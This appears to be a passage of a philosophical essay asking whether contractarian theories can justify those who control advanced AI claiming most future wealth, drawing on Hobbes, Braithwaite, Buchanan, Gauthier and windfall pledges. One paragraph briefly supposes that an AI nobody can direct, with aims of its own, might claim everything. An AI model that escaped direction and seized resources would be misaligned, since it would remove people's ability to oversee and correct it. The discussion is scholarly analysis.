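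### From using AI to doing without people

AI has spread quickly through workplaces. In September 2023, only 3.7 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used it, according to Employ America, a policy research group. By mid-2026, two thirds of the managers in a survey of 1,435 German firms were using it daily or several times a week (Rost and Stephany 2026, *Will AI Replace Juniors?*). The surveys asked different questions in different countries, so the comparison only suggests an increase. A firm whose staff use AI every day may also still need those staff to operate.

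Rost and Stephany studied when managers would choose AI over a person. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, with the work randomly described either as standardized or as requiring judgment, knowledge of context and independent problem-solving. Managers given the complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. They also rated human oversight as more important, but only by 0.15 points.

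Managers in the same survey expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced workers over the next two years, with a larger drop for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced workers would rise, because somebody has to check what AI produces. The survey covers expectations rather than actual hiring, and large firms are overrepresented, but it is still a reason to doubt that experience will protect workers for long. Experience could protect some of them for a while, because firms that stop training beginners will eventually have fewer experienced workers, who will be harder to replace until AI can do their jobs.

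This evidence shows that most workers in rich countries still have labor leverage, which they can use to bargain before the AI transition is over. It can't establish whether AI will one day do all the work. A labor market can look healthy shortly before wages collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model, and the losses among young workers don't prove that older workers are next.

The figures also come from two rich countries, while the argument for present people concerns everyone alive. A subsistence farmer in Malawi has almost no labor leverage over an AI company in California, because the company buys almost nothing that depends on his work, so the AI transition can't take much leverage away from him. A contractarian who bases people's claims on their labor therefore already leaves out many living people. The objection's second premise, that most people's bargaining power rests on their labor,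 is truer of workers bargaining with their employers than of humanity bargaining with those who control advanced AI.

### The chain of control over AI

Many parties besides the controllers could stop the most capable AI systems by withholding something the systems need. A chip maker, for example, has leverage without being a controller, because it can refuse to sell chips to a developer but can't give orders to the developer's models.

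| Party | What it can withhold or do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Withhold new chips | Specialized machines, electricity, customers |
| Data-center owners | Cut off computing | Chips, electricity, permits |
| Developers' executives and boards | Direct the models or withdraw them | Computing, staff, money |
| Developers' staff | Stop work, leave, leak or sabotage | Pay, and access that executives can revoke |
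| Governments | Refuse permits and exports, regulate, seize | Revenue, officials and soldiers who obey |

Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC relies on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make. Leverage depends on having no rival suppliers, and in that respect ASML's position is the strongest of the three, while Google already designs its own chips. But if a chip maker stopped deliveries, every existing chip would keep running, so it would take time to do much harm. A data-center owner could cut a developer off within minutes. The record construction spending of October 2026 suggests that developers badly want more computing, though several data-center owners compete to supply it and some developers own their data centers.

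Executives and boards come closest to directing AI, but their authority depends on other people accepting it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days, Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. Although the board had the legal power to dismiss him, the employees had leverage because the company's value depended on them, they were hard to replace, and they could work elsewhere.

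In July 2026, AI company employees used a milder method, a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A letter deprives a company of nothing unless the people behind it are prepared to stop working. Their leverage also depends on the companies still needing their work, and AI companies are trying to automate AI research. If the companies succeed, these employees could lose their leverage before bricklayers and nurses do.

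Governments can regulate every other party in the table, but in September 2026 the US government relied on voluntary commitments. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump and the heads of six companies had signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This doesn't prove that the companies are stronger than the state, since a government that could compel them may prefer to ask. Anyone making the power-tracking claim would presumably have to count the government's power to seize a company, which exists even if nobody uses it.

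### If claims follow power, a stronger party can always displace the owner

Suppose a developer's owners claim most of the cosmic endowment because they control the most capable AI. A government that can seize the company is more powerful than they are, so by the power-tracking claim its share should be larger. But the government needs soldiers and police to seize anything, so whoever those forces obey has a stronger claim than the government. If AI systems replace the soldiers, the strongest claim passes to whoever can direct those systems, or to the systems themselves if nobody can.

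Roman emperors had this problem with their bodyguards, the Praetorian Guard. In AD 193 the guards murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne to a rich senator, Didius Julianus. Julianus ruled for nine weeks, until Septimius Severus marched on Rome with a larger army. On the power-tracking claim, the just distribution of the empire's wealth would have changed with each of these shifts in power.

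A contractarian could measure power from moment to moment, but then any seizure becomes just once it succeeds, and nobody can make plans around what they own. Alternatively, he could wait to see who ends up strongest, but then he can't tell anyone what justice requires until the struggle is over. Either way, the controllers can't use the power-tracking claim to defend what they hold against someone stronger. That should worry an AI executive who finds the claim attractive, but it shouldn't reassure people without power, because the regress only moves the endowment from one powerful party to another.

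The last step creates a further difficulty for anyone who wants to exclude future beings. The argument for present people leaves out digital minds because they can neither benefit nor harm anyone, but that is true only until someone makes them. An AI that nobody can direct would be one of these minds. If it had aims of its own, it would pass the same test once it existed, and under the power-tracking claim it might then get everything.

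Hobbes accepted that enough power could make a bargain unnecessary. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he says God's right to rule over people comes from his "irresistible power", not from having created them. In the state of nature, Hobbes says, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. People give this right up and agree on a sovereign only because none of them can enforce it. If one man had been irresistible, he could have ruled the rest as he saw fit, without their consent. Hobbes applies the same reasoning to Job, whom God could justly afflict although Job had done nothing to deserve it.

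Hobbes uses "right" to mean a liberty to do something. A controller with irresistible power who took every galaxy would therefore wrong nobody, but neither would a rival who later became strong enough to take them back. Hobbes also says, in chapter 21, that subjects owe a sovereign obedience only as long as he can protect them. His theory therefore supports only part of the objection. It lets the strongest party take nearly everything, but gives that party no title to keep it after losing power.

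Hobbes thought that only God was irresistible. Any human ruler has to sleep, and needs other people to guard him, feed him and carry out his orders. A controller whose machines did these jobs would be closer to irresistible than any king has been, if the machines obeyed him.

### Whether mutual dependence spreads power widely

The regress assumes that every party faces another that can displace it and doesn't need it. In practice, the powerful usually need one another. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), Hume points out that the people always outnumber their rulers. A sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion."

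Something similar happened in the United States in 1952. During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he returned the mills, although he commanded an army and the Court did not. The steelworkers then went on strike for more than seven weeks. Even as president, Truman depended on officials and voters who expected him to obey the Court, and on workers to make the steel he needed.

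The parties in the AI chain depend on one another in the same way. A government that seized a developer would still need its engineers, and the engineers would still need chips. Even a government that controlled the whole chain at home might face a foreign rival, as the United States and China face each other. If claims follow power, this dependence would keep any single party from taking the whole endowment.

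The number of parties with leverage could still be small. Suppose that chip makers, data-center owners, developers' executives, developers' staff and one government can together create a surplus of 100, and that nothing is possible without all five. Both Nash's rule and Gauthier's would give each of them 20. If everyone else together could add 1 to the total, Gauthier's limit on claims would let each of the five claim 101 and everyone else only 1, which would leave everyone else with about 0.2 in total. If the five groups had a million members between them, they would be about one in 8,000 of the people alive.

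Today many more people have some leverage than this example suggests. Chip factories need cleaners and electricians, the engineers need food, and governments collect much of their revenue from people's wages. Cleaners as a group are hard to replace, even though any one of them is easy to replace. Mutual dependence includes much of the population because AI can't yet do most of this work.

Automation would remove these dependencies one at a time. Truman had a reason to worry about steelworkers only because the mills couldn't run without them. A sultan with robot guards wouldn't need to care what his guards thought. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies instead of wages would have to keep the companies satisfied, but it could neglect workers. Each party in the chain would need fewer people outside the chain, even if the parties still needed one another.

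An elected government is the actor most likely to pass some of its power on to the majority, because its leaders need the majority's votes whether or not they need its labor. But votes constrain a government only while the soldiers, officials and machines that carry out its orders obey whoever won the election.

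## Whether power gained by threats or by arriving first creates a claim

Richard Braithwaite of Cambridge was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem in ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021). In a 1954 lecture, he described two bachelors in adjoining flats, Luke, who plays the piano, and Matthew, who plays the trumpet. Each can hear the other through the wall. Braithwaite concluded that a fair division of their evenings would have Matthew play on 26 for every 17 of Luke's. Matthew gets the extra evenings only because he minds the noise less, which makes the case a useful test of the power-tracking claim.

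Scores like these, which measure both men's satisfaction in a common unit, lead to Braithwaite's answer:

| What happens | Luke's score | Matthew's score |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 35 | 12 |
| Matthew plays alone | 20 | 40 |
| Both play at once | 5 | 8 |
| Neither plays | 10 | 4 |

Suppose the two men fall out, and each does whatever leaves him furthest ahead of the other, or least far behind. Luke then does better by playing whatever Matthew does, and if Luke plays, Matthew does better by playing too. So both play every evening, and the noise leaves Matthew 3 points ahead. Braithwaite's method selects the best arrangement that preserves this lead. Matthew plays on 26 evenings out of 43 and Luke on the other 17, which gives Luke an average of about 25.9 points and Matthew about 28.9. Each gains about 20.9 points over the noise, so their gains are equal, as they were in the four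 cases of controllers and workers.

The unequal division of evenings comes entirely from the fallback. If the fallback were silence, which leaves Luke 6 points ahead, the same method would give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17. Playing at the same time is purely a threat, since neither man would choose it for its own sake. If Matthew were already playing, Luke would score 20 by keeping quiet and 5 by joining in.

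The method needs a common unit to determine who is ahead. In a review of Braithwaite's published lecture, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Patrick Suppes (1958) admired his attempt to supply one. But Suppes doubted that the geometry behind it would much influence two bachelors deciding whether to take an arbitrator's advice.

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, traces the result to one difference between the men. Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while Luke would rather have silence. If their preferences were reversed, Luke would have the advantage. Rawls then imagines that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and that Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. On Braithwaite's method it is now fair for Matthew to drum whenever he likes, and Rawls concludes that "certainly something has gone wrong."

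The drummer resembles the controllers in Case 3 more closely than the trumpeter does, because the drummer wants nothing from Luke, just as controllers with fully independent AI want nothing from workers. Luke can play his sonatas in peace only when the drummer happens to be out. The trumpeter, by contrast, wants Luke to be quiet on some evenings and gives up other evenings in return.

Rawls thought morality was missing, and he added it through the procedure. People must propose principles for judging complaints before they know what their own future complaints will be, and the principles then bind them. Each will choose as if an enemy would assign him his place. Matthew, for example, might one day live next to a drummer, so he would hesitate to propose that whoever minds noise less gets more evenings.

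But Rawls also assumed, in 1958, that the parties were equal enough in power that none could normally dominate the rest. A controller who expects to stay dominant need not fear anyone else's threats. In a later passage, which Otsuka (2025) quotes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls says that a fair agreement between free and equal persons must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Contractualists can accept this. A contractarian will object that it assumes the answer, because self-interested parties bring exactly these advantages to a bargain. Rawls allows that game theory may describe how rational egoists behave, but denies that this description is an account of fairness.

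Barry (1979), in *Don't Shoot The Trumpeter*, objects instead that Braithwaite and those who proposed rival solutions all divide satisfaction, when in his view they should divide opportunity. Under his approach, how much each man minds the noise might not matter.

Threats may sometimes affect what is just. Unions threaten to strike and employers threaten to hire someone else, and few people think the resulting wage is unjust for that reason alone. But a worker who strikes withholds his own labor, while Matthew threatens to spoil Luke's evenings. A contractarian might accept leverage gained by withholding but reject leverage gained by harming. James Buchanan and David Gauthier disagree about whether a contractarian can draw this distinction.

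### Buchanan starts from what conflict would produce

The economist James Buchanan wanted a theory of the social contract that would apply even to very unequal people. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people on an island without law. One puts in six units of effort and gets ten bananas, and the other puts in five and gets twelve. Each sees that he might get more bananas by stealing than by picking, so both begin to raid and to spend time hiding and guarding what they have. They continue until neither can do better by dividing his effort differently between picking, guarding and stealing. Another economist, Winston Bush, had called the resulting holdings the "natural distribution", and Buchanan makes it the fallback for all later bargaining.

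Raiding and guarding waste effort, so both people gain by cutting back, and their first contract is a kind of disarmament. Neither has to accept that the other has any right to the bananas he holds. The contract also doesn't have to let people keep what they produce. A talented thief may live better by raiding than by picking, and if so, he won't agree to a rule that makes him pick his own bananas.

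If one of two people is much stronger, he may be able to kill the other, but he may prefer to let the weaker one work and then take nearly everything. *Constitutional Contract* compares the likely agreement to a slave contract, in which the weak produce goods for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence, which they might not have secured otherwise.

Meadowcroft (2023) explains in *Exchanges with and without the sword* that Buchanan did not approve of slavery. Buchanan used the slave contract to explain how slavery could arise between very unequal people, and he called slavery self-evidently unfair. Using his theory to show that the AI controllers' share is just therefore goes beyond his own use of it. But Buchanan also denied that people have rights before they agree on any, and he thought agreement was the only standard for judging institutions. On that view, the weaker party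 has little basis for objecting to terms they have accepted.

Suppose that in Case 4 the controllers would seize the workers' land if the two groups failed to agree, and would spend everything they gained from it on guarding it. The controllers would still have 990, the workers would have 5, and the remaining 25 would be wasted. Starting from Buchanan's fallback, the two groups split the 25 they save by not fighting, so the workers end up with 17.5 and the controllers with 1,002.5. In effect, the workers pay 12.5 a year in tribute to be left alone. Like the thief, the controllers would refuse a rule that let everyone keep what they produce, because it would leave them with only 990.

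The workers may end up even worse off than slaves. A master needs his slave's work, and the slave can do it well or badly. According to Meadowcroft, Buchanan thought this gave them something to bargain over, whereas a person with no discretion would be like a clock. Controllers whose machines do everything don't need slaves. Suppose the controllers' output would rise from 990 to 1,030 if they removed the workers and used their land. The workers produce only 30, so they couldn't pay enough tribute to match that gain of 40. There would be no surplus to divide, and the workers would get nothing. *Constitutional Contract* also allows for this outcome, since it accepts that where people differ enough in strength, the conflict may end only when the survivors have the territory to themselves.

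Meadowcroft proposes to repair the theory by adding a right of exit, under which an arrangement counts as a genuine exchange only if the weaker party is free to leave it. In Case 4, the workers could then stop paying tribute and return to their farms, if they still had them. But a right to leave is only as valuable as the alternatives available, and it would not give the workers any of the 990.

### Gauthier starts from a position without coercion

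In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argues that the bargain must start from a position in which nobody has taken advantage of anybody. He rejects both the natural distribution as a fallback and the economist John Harsanyi's alternative, the threat point, where each party does its worst to the other.

Gauthier argues for this with a story about masters and slaves. The masters have to pay for chains and guards, so both sides could gain if the slaves agreed to go on working without them. Suppose the slaves grow 100 sacks of grain, of which the guards get 20, the slaves 20 and the masters 60. If the masters dismissed the guards and shared the saving equally, the slaves would have 30 and the masters 70. But Gauthier points out that once the chains were gone, the slaves would walk away. They accepted the bargain only because of the chains, so they would no longer have a reason to keep it.

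Buchanan replied to Gauthier in 1988 that the coercion belonged to the anarchy before the contract, and that the slave had no independent life to go back to while a potential master was around. In a passage that Meadowcroft quotes, Buchanan asked, "If a slave cannot survive independently, can he be said to be coerced?" By the same reasoning, controllers who had taken all the farmland could deny that they were coercing people who no longer had farms. That is a good reason to doubt the reply, because it lets the stronger party remove an alternative and then use its absence to deny coercion.

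Gauthier's proviso, the rule that no one may better their own position by worsening another's, excludes gains of this kind. Hubin and Lambeth (1988) explain in *Providing for Rights* that he measures both changes against what would have happened in the other person's absence. A master worsens a slave's position if the slave would have been better off in the master's absence, and betters his own position through the slave if he is better off than he would have been in the slave's absence. Slavery normally meets both conditions, so the proviso forbids it. Lehning (1990) stresses in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier's proviso prohibits worsening someone's situation but not failing to better it.

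The controllers in Case 4 violate the proviso when they demand tribute. The tribute raises their share from 990 to 1,002.5 and cuts the workers' share from 30 to 17.5, a transfer of about 1.2 percent of total output. Without the threat, Case 4 is the same as Case 3, and the workers get their 30.

The proviso gives the workers no part of the new wealth. Gauthier imagines several Robinson Crusoes, each living on a separate island and providing for himself from what he finds there. He says the outcome, whatever it is, "could not be unjustified". He thinks an energetic Crusoe owes a lazy one nothing, even if the energetic one could send supplies across. If the controllers' AI counts as their island, the controllers owe the workers nothing either.

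Gauthier partly accepts the power-tracking claim. In his view, a party's just share doesn't increase with the harm it can do to others, but it does increase with what the party contributes, which favors those who control advanced AI.

The proviso also has an exception that lets people worsen others' situations when necessary to avoid worsening their own. Hubin and Lambeth object that a person could then do enormous harm to escape a trivial loss. According to Torek's work on Gauthier and Nozick's theories of property, Gauthier does require the person to keep the harm as small as possible. But the smallest possible harm may still be enormous. A controller might claim the exception if taking over a country's farmland were the only way to avoid falling slightly behind a rival.

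### Taking galaxies that nobody owns

The proviso comes from John Locke, who thought that people who work unowned land come to own it if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Taken literally, this condition would severely limit the controllers. A company could meet it if it took one galaxy out of 4 billion, but not if it took them all.

Robert Nozick and Gauthier read Locke as asking whether taking a resource leaves other people worse off, and Gauthier builds his proviso on this reading. If the controllers had never existed, most people now alive would never have reached another galaxy, so they are no worse off if the controllers take one galaxy or all 4 billion. The proviso therefore permits the taking, and it can protect what people already have without giving them any share of the cosmic endowment.

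One reply is that people lose their freedom to use the galaxies, but that freedom is worth little to someone who can't reach them. It might have become valuable later, since without today's controllers humanity might have built the ships more slowly, over several centuries. Most of the people aboard would then have been born long after the AI transition, and someone who has argued that the unborn have no claims can't appeal to their loss. That person would have to show that people alive today would have lived long enough to go, which seems unlikely without advanced AI.

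Rival controllers have a better complaint. Suppose two companies send ships to the same galaxy and one arrives a year before the other. The slower company is worse off because it would have had the galaxy if the faster one had not existed. In Nozick's version, which Hubin and Lambeth quote, nobody gets a permanent title to an unowned thing if taking it worsens the position of people who can no longer use it. The faster company's title would then be in doubt, but only because of the slower company, since a villager with no spaceship would have no complaint against either. Nozick's rule therefore protects people roughly in proportion to what they could have taken for themselves, which nearly brings back the power-tracking claim. Gauthier's rule doesn't protect even the slower company, because the faster one would have taken the galaxy anyway and so gained nothing from having a rival.

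People might also be worse off because they hate the thought of a few firms owning space. Gauthier measures better and worse by people's preferences, so this loss seems to count. Hubin and Lambeth think preferences would then count for far too much. They ask whether earlier generations could have given us a strong moral reason not to explore space just by fervently wanting us not to. They also imagine two farmers at opposite ends of a valley. Each would most like to outdo a neighbor, but would rather have the valley to himself than be outdone. The better farmer then violates the proviso just by farming well, because he is better off than he would be alone and his neighbor is worse off. Gauthier avoids such results by assuming that the parties take no interest in how others fare, but that assumption also rules out counting resentment at someone else's galaxies.

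The proviso may protect people on Earth less than it seems to. Gauthier describes a man who fishes along a river and dumps his waste in the water, killing many of the fish downstream, where others fish. Gauthier says the man does not violate the proviso, because he would have dumped the waste even if nobody had lived downstream, so he isn't bettering himself through his neighbors. A controller who surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left the Earth in the dark could defend himself in the same way, since he would have wanted the sunlight even if the Earth had been empty.

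The answer depends largely on which of Gauthier's formulations one uses. He also says that the proviso prohibits worsening others' situations except to avoid worsening one's own, and under that wording the controller would have to leave the sunlight alone. Hubin and Lambeth consider this wording misleading, given the river example. The workers in Case 4 face the same uncertainty. If the controllers want tribute, the proviso clearly restores the workers' 30. If the controllers want only the bare ground under the farms, they would be just as well off had the workers never been there. Gauthier intends the proviso to support property rights, so he would presumably want to protect the farms, but the test he applies to the river doesn't obviously protect them.

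### What the makers of AI may owe for writing, taxes and risk

The comparison with Robinson Crusoe assumes that the controllers made their machines alone, which is false. Developers trained their models on text and images that millions of other people had made. Taxpayers financed much of the earlier research and the schooling of today's researchers. Without these contributions, the developers would not have such models, so they are better off than they would have been in other people's absence.

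They have made some of those people worse off but not others. A translator who loses her clients to a model trained on her own translations is worse off than if the developer had never existed, so the proviso would require the developer to compensate her. Someone whose old forum posts went into the same model has probably lost nothing.

Hubin and Lambeth describe a much more serious case of using people without making their lives worse. Their Dr. Demento puts people into a trance at night, makes them work in his laboratory, and sends them home rested and unaware. The proviso forbids this if their wish not to be used matters, but not if only the effects on their lives do. A writer who objects to the use of her books in AI training could appeal to the same wish. But then a contractarian has to explain why her preference counts when the preferences of people who hate space settlement do not.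 He could say that the developer uses her work while a settler uses nothing of theirs. That distinction is sensible, but it goes beyond measuring who is better or worse off.

Paying people for their losses would leave them with about what they had before. To claim a share of the new wealth, they would also have to argue that they helped produce it. If that argument succeeded, it would lower the controllers' fallback. Suppose that without other people's writing and taxes, the controllers would have only the 20 they had in Case 1. The workers would have 30 alone, and together the two groups would still produce 1,020. The surplus would be 970, and splitting it evenly would leave the workers with 515 in total, slightly more than half of everything.

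The controllers have a strong answer. On Hubin and Lambeth's account of Gauthier, the bargain starts from where the parties would be if they had never violated one another's rights. In that world, the developers might have bought licenses, or made do with old books that anyone may copy. Their fallback would be 990 minus the price of the licenses. That price could be low, since no single writer is essential and writers compete with one another. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, or about $3,000 a book. That is a large settlement, but it is nothing like a share of what AI might eventually earn. Taxpayers are in a similar position, because the research they paid for was mostly open to anyone, and nobody promised them a share of the profits.

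Writers and taxpayers could answer that they would have held out for more if they had bargained together and known what was coming. This may be true, since writers as a group, though not individually, could have withheld something the developers needed. But they would need an argument about what a collective bargain would have produced, and Gauthier's proviso alone doesn't supply one.

The risks of the AI transition give people another possible claim. Gauthier measures people's positions by expected utility, which weighs each outcome by how likely it is. So a developer who exposes people to danger may worsen their position even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the workers face a 5 percent chance of losing all of their 30. They would need about 31.6 if things go well to be as well off on average as before, so the controllers would owe them about 1.6 out of 990.

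That calculation treats losing everything as only a loss of income, but the danger may be death. If someone's life is already 95 percent as good as any amount of wealth could make it, no number of galaxies can compensate him for a risk of death above 5 percent. Facing such a risk, he has a reason to demand that the developers stop or make their systems safer. He would have a veto, which he might trade for a share if the risk could be brought low enough.

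Developers could answer that if they had not imposed the risk, a more careless rival would have imposed the same risk or a greater one. Under the absence test, this is a surprisingly good defense. Hubin and Lambeth imagine two slave owners, one horribly cruel and the other even worse. If the first owner weren't there, his slaves would belong to the second, so the first can say he has not worsened their position. Every developer except the most reckless could use this argument, and the public would bear the risk without anyone having violated the proviso. A contractarian could avoid this result by asking how people would fare if all the developers were absent together. That is the more sensible question, but Gauthier's test compares one party's presence with its absence, so the contractarian would have to justify treating rivals as a single party.

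A developer might also use the upstream fisherman's defense that he would have run the same risk on an empty planet. This is less convincing from the developer, because he needed other people's writing and money to train his models. The complaint about risk is therefore stronger when people combine it with the complaint about data.

### Whether the controllers have any reason to accept the proviso

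Under a mutual-advantage theory, nobody could collect these debts unless the controllers had their own reasons to accept the proviso. Gauthier tries to supply those reasons. He thinks rational people cooperate only with those who offer fair terms, a disposition he calls narrow compliance. Anyone who wants their cooperation must therefore enter the bargain without gains from coercion.

Suppose the workers refuse any deal that reflects a threat. In Case 1 the controllers would get 45 from a fair deal and 20 from no deal, so they have a strong reason to give up threats. In Case 2 they would get 995 from a fair deal and 990 from no deal. In Case 4 they would get 990 either way, because a fair deal would give them no surplus. Their incentive to accept the proviso therefore falls from 25 to 5 to nothing as AI becomes able to operate without workers. The workers could end up with 5 by refusing terms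 that would have given them 17.5.

Insisting on fairness may not have been rational even before AI. Koons (1994) reports an objection by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman that it is almost never rational to be narrowly compliant, that is, to cooperate only on fair terms, because whether this benefits someone depends on what other people will do. If most people will accept somewhat unfair terms, someone who refuses them misses out on deals. Refusing is effective only when many people do it, and people who all follow their own interests can't be sure that others will.

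Gauthier also argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable. Such cooperation depends on ideologies, entrenched history and "differential technologies", and in his example the bargain between masters and slaves collapses when the guards leave. But the masters considered dismissing the guards only because guards were expensive. If machines could watch the slaves at almost no cost, the masters would have no reason to take off the chains. Advanced AI could therefore make unequal technology a very durable foundation for an unfair arrangement, although Gauthier considered it a weak one.

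Even some contractarians think he chose the wrong baseline. Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, argues that people should compare an agreement with what would happen if they failed to agree, not with a world in which they had never met. A self-interested party actually faces the first comparison. Controllers who can demand tribute will compare 1,002.5 with 990, and won't care that the workers would have had 30 without them.

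A controller who already thought it wrong to take advantage of people would accept the proviso without any of these arguments, but Gauthier set out to derive morality from people's choices without assuming that they have moral beliefs. A contractarian could still add the proviso as a separate premise. This may be his best option, since it lets him condemn slavery and tribute, but he would then have to explain why fairness forbids the controllers from taking the workers' 30 and yet doesn't give the workers a share of the galaxies.

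## Whether an agreement made before the transition protects everyone alive

A contractarian can also answer the objection by placing the bargain before the AI transition, so that everyone's share is fixed while the controllers still need workers. This reply needs no moral premise such as the proviso. But it works only if people can stop the transition and the controllers still hand over the agreed shares once they no longer have to.

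### Case 5: workers who can block the transition

Suppose the workers can block the AI transition and will do so unless the two groups agree on terms. Their fallback is then Case 1, the economy before AI, where the controllers had 45 and the workers 55. With AI, the two groups can have 1,020 between them, a surplus of 920. Splitting the surplus equally gives the controllers 505 and the workers 515. In Case 3, where the controllers already had independent AI, the workers kept only 30.

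Bargaining weights matter much more here than in Case 2. If the controllers have a weight of 0.9, they take 828 of the surplus and the workers end up with 147. The workers' amount is about 14 percent of the total, but more than twice what they had before AI.

The workers may have only some chance of blocking the transition. If they try and fail, the two groups end up in Case 3.

| Chance that the workers could block the transition | Workers get, equal weights | Workers get, controllers' weight 0.9 |
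|---|---|---|
| Certain | 515 | 147 |
| One in two | 272.5 | 88.5 |
| One in ten | 78.5 | 41.7 |
| None | 30 | 30 |

Against controllers with a weight of 0.9, the workers need slightly more than a one-in-five chance of success to end up better off than before AI. The ability to delay the transition is worth much less. Workers who could delay it for only one of the next hundred years would be in the same position as people with a 1 percent chance of blocking it, and would get about 35 even with equal weights.

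Gauthier's proviso permits this kind of leverage. If workers refuse to build AI, or vote to forbid it, the controllers still have 45, which is more than the 20 they would have had without the workers, when there would also have been no AI.

### Who could stop the transition

Outside the example, nobody holds this veto alone. The US government could forbid American companies to train more capable models, but Chinese companies would carry on, and the reverse is also true. The two governments could probably stop the transition together. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed US-Chinese slowdown, points out that the companies that design AI chips and the factories that make them are all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two.

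The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, could cause long delays by refusing to cooperate, and so could South Korea, which makes most of the memory that AI chips use. But each of them relies on a larger power for its defense or its trade, so it would struggle to keep refusing. India, Nigeria and Brazil have much less leverage despite their far larger populations, and Malawi has effectively none. If India, Nigeria or Brazil refused to host data centers, developers would build them somewhere else.

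Leverage also varies within each country. About 240 million Americans, or 3 percent of the people alive, can vote, and a majority of them could elect a Congress that banned advanced AI. Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. An engineer at ASML could help organize a strike that stopped deliveries, while a Dutch schoolteacher could only vote and protest. Mohseni points out that if governments tried to govern AI by controlling chips and data centers, most people would depend on how those in control treated them.

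All the world's workers together could stop the transition by going on strike, and a contractarian could argue that this gives them bargaining power. But each worker would be better off if the others went on strike while he kept his wages, and the workers have no organization that could hold them together. If an imaginary strike is enough to give people a claim, the theory no longer bases claims on what people can actually do. The alternative is to let governments bargain for their citizens. The citizens of Malawi would then gain nothing from the bargaining, because their government has no leverage, and the citizens of China would get only what their government chose to pass on.

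### Insurance for contenders who don't know who will win

The strongest parties might want an early agreement even if nobody could force them to make one. Suppose five companies or states are racing to build advanced AI. Each has a 20 percent chance of winning 1,000 units of resources, and the losers get nothing. Let a party's payoff be

log10(1 + units)

so that 9 units give a payoff of 1, 99 units give 2, and 999 give 3. Each further unit matters less than the one before. The gamble is worth a fifth of 3, or 0.60, while an equal share of 200 units is worth 2.30. Even 3 guaranteed units would be worth slightly more than the gamble. All five contenders therefore have a strong reason to agree on equal shares before they find out who will win.

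The argument resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that the contenders' ignorance is real. This ignorance makes the argument acceptable to a contractarian, but it also limits whom the agreement protects. A villager in Malawi knows she will not win the race. If the five contenders extended the agreement to a sixth party with no chance of winning, each share would fall to 167 units and each payoff to 2.22, and the five would get nothing in return.

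If a sixth party had even a 1 percent chance and the other five ignored it, each of the five would have a 99 percent chance of getting 200 units and would otherwise get nothing, which is worth 2.28. The five would do better by giving the sixth party anything up to about 52 units in exchange for its chance. So insurance may reward a weak contender generously, but it gives nothing to someone with no chance.

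If the five gave half of the resources to the rest of humanity, each of them would still have 100 units and a payoff of 2.00, far better than the 0.60 from the gamble. But they would do even better by keeping that half, so a contractarian can't derive the gift from their interests.

The argument also depends on the contenders caring much less about their second hundred units than about their first. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, thinks that 10 solar systems would satisfy most personal wants about as well as 1,000 galaxies, but he adds that many people also want to be ahead of others. The essay *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* disputes the first point, arguing that resources ultimately provide years of life and thought, which increase almost in proportion to the amount a person controls. If a contender's payoff rose in exact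 proportion to resources, a 20 percent chance of 1,000 units would be worth as much as a certain 200, so the contender would have no reason to insure.

Finally, once one contender's chance of winning passes about 77 percent, it prefers the gamble to an equal share, and the opportunity for an equal split disappears. It might still accept a larger share, but the other four would get less with every month they waited.

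### Pledges to share a windfall

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed using this uncertainty by having AI companies promise in advance to share with all of humanity any profits above a threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise costs a company little while it thinks it will never earn that much.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if those profits ever reached a substantial fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rate would rise with profits, like a progressive income tax. They argued that American company directors could lawfully sign such a contract, partly because it would bring goodwill at little expected cost.

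No leading AI company appears to have signed an agreement to share the gains from advanced AI with everyone alive. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything beyond the caps to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, OpenAI removed the caps and gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the company instead. The nonprofit may do better this way if OpenAI becomes merely a very profitable company. But it has probably given up most of what it would have received if AI produces almost unlimited wealth, which is when the caps would have mattered most.

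The change shows how such a pledge can fail. OpenAI needed money, investors disliked the caps, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have objected in court. Each had some influence on the result, but humanity, the intended beneficiary, had no way to withhold anything.

### Whether the stronger party would keep the agreement

In Case 5, the workers have to carry out their side of the agreement first, by letting the transition go ahead, and then wait for the controllers to pay them 515 a year. Hobbes warns in *Leviathan* that whoever goes first has no assurance that the other side will do its part, because "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle men's ambition" unless people fear some power that can punish them.

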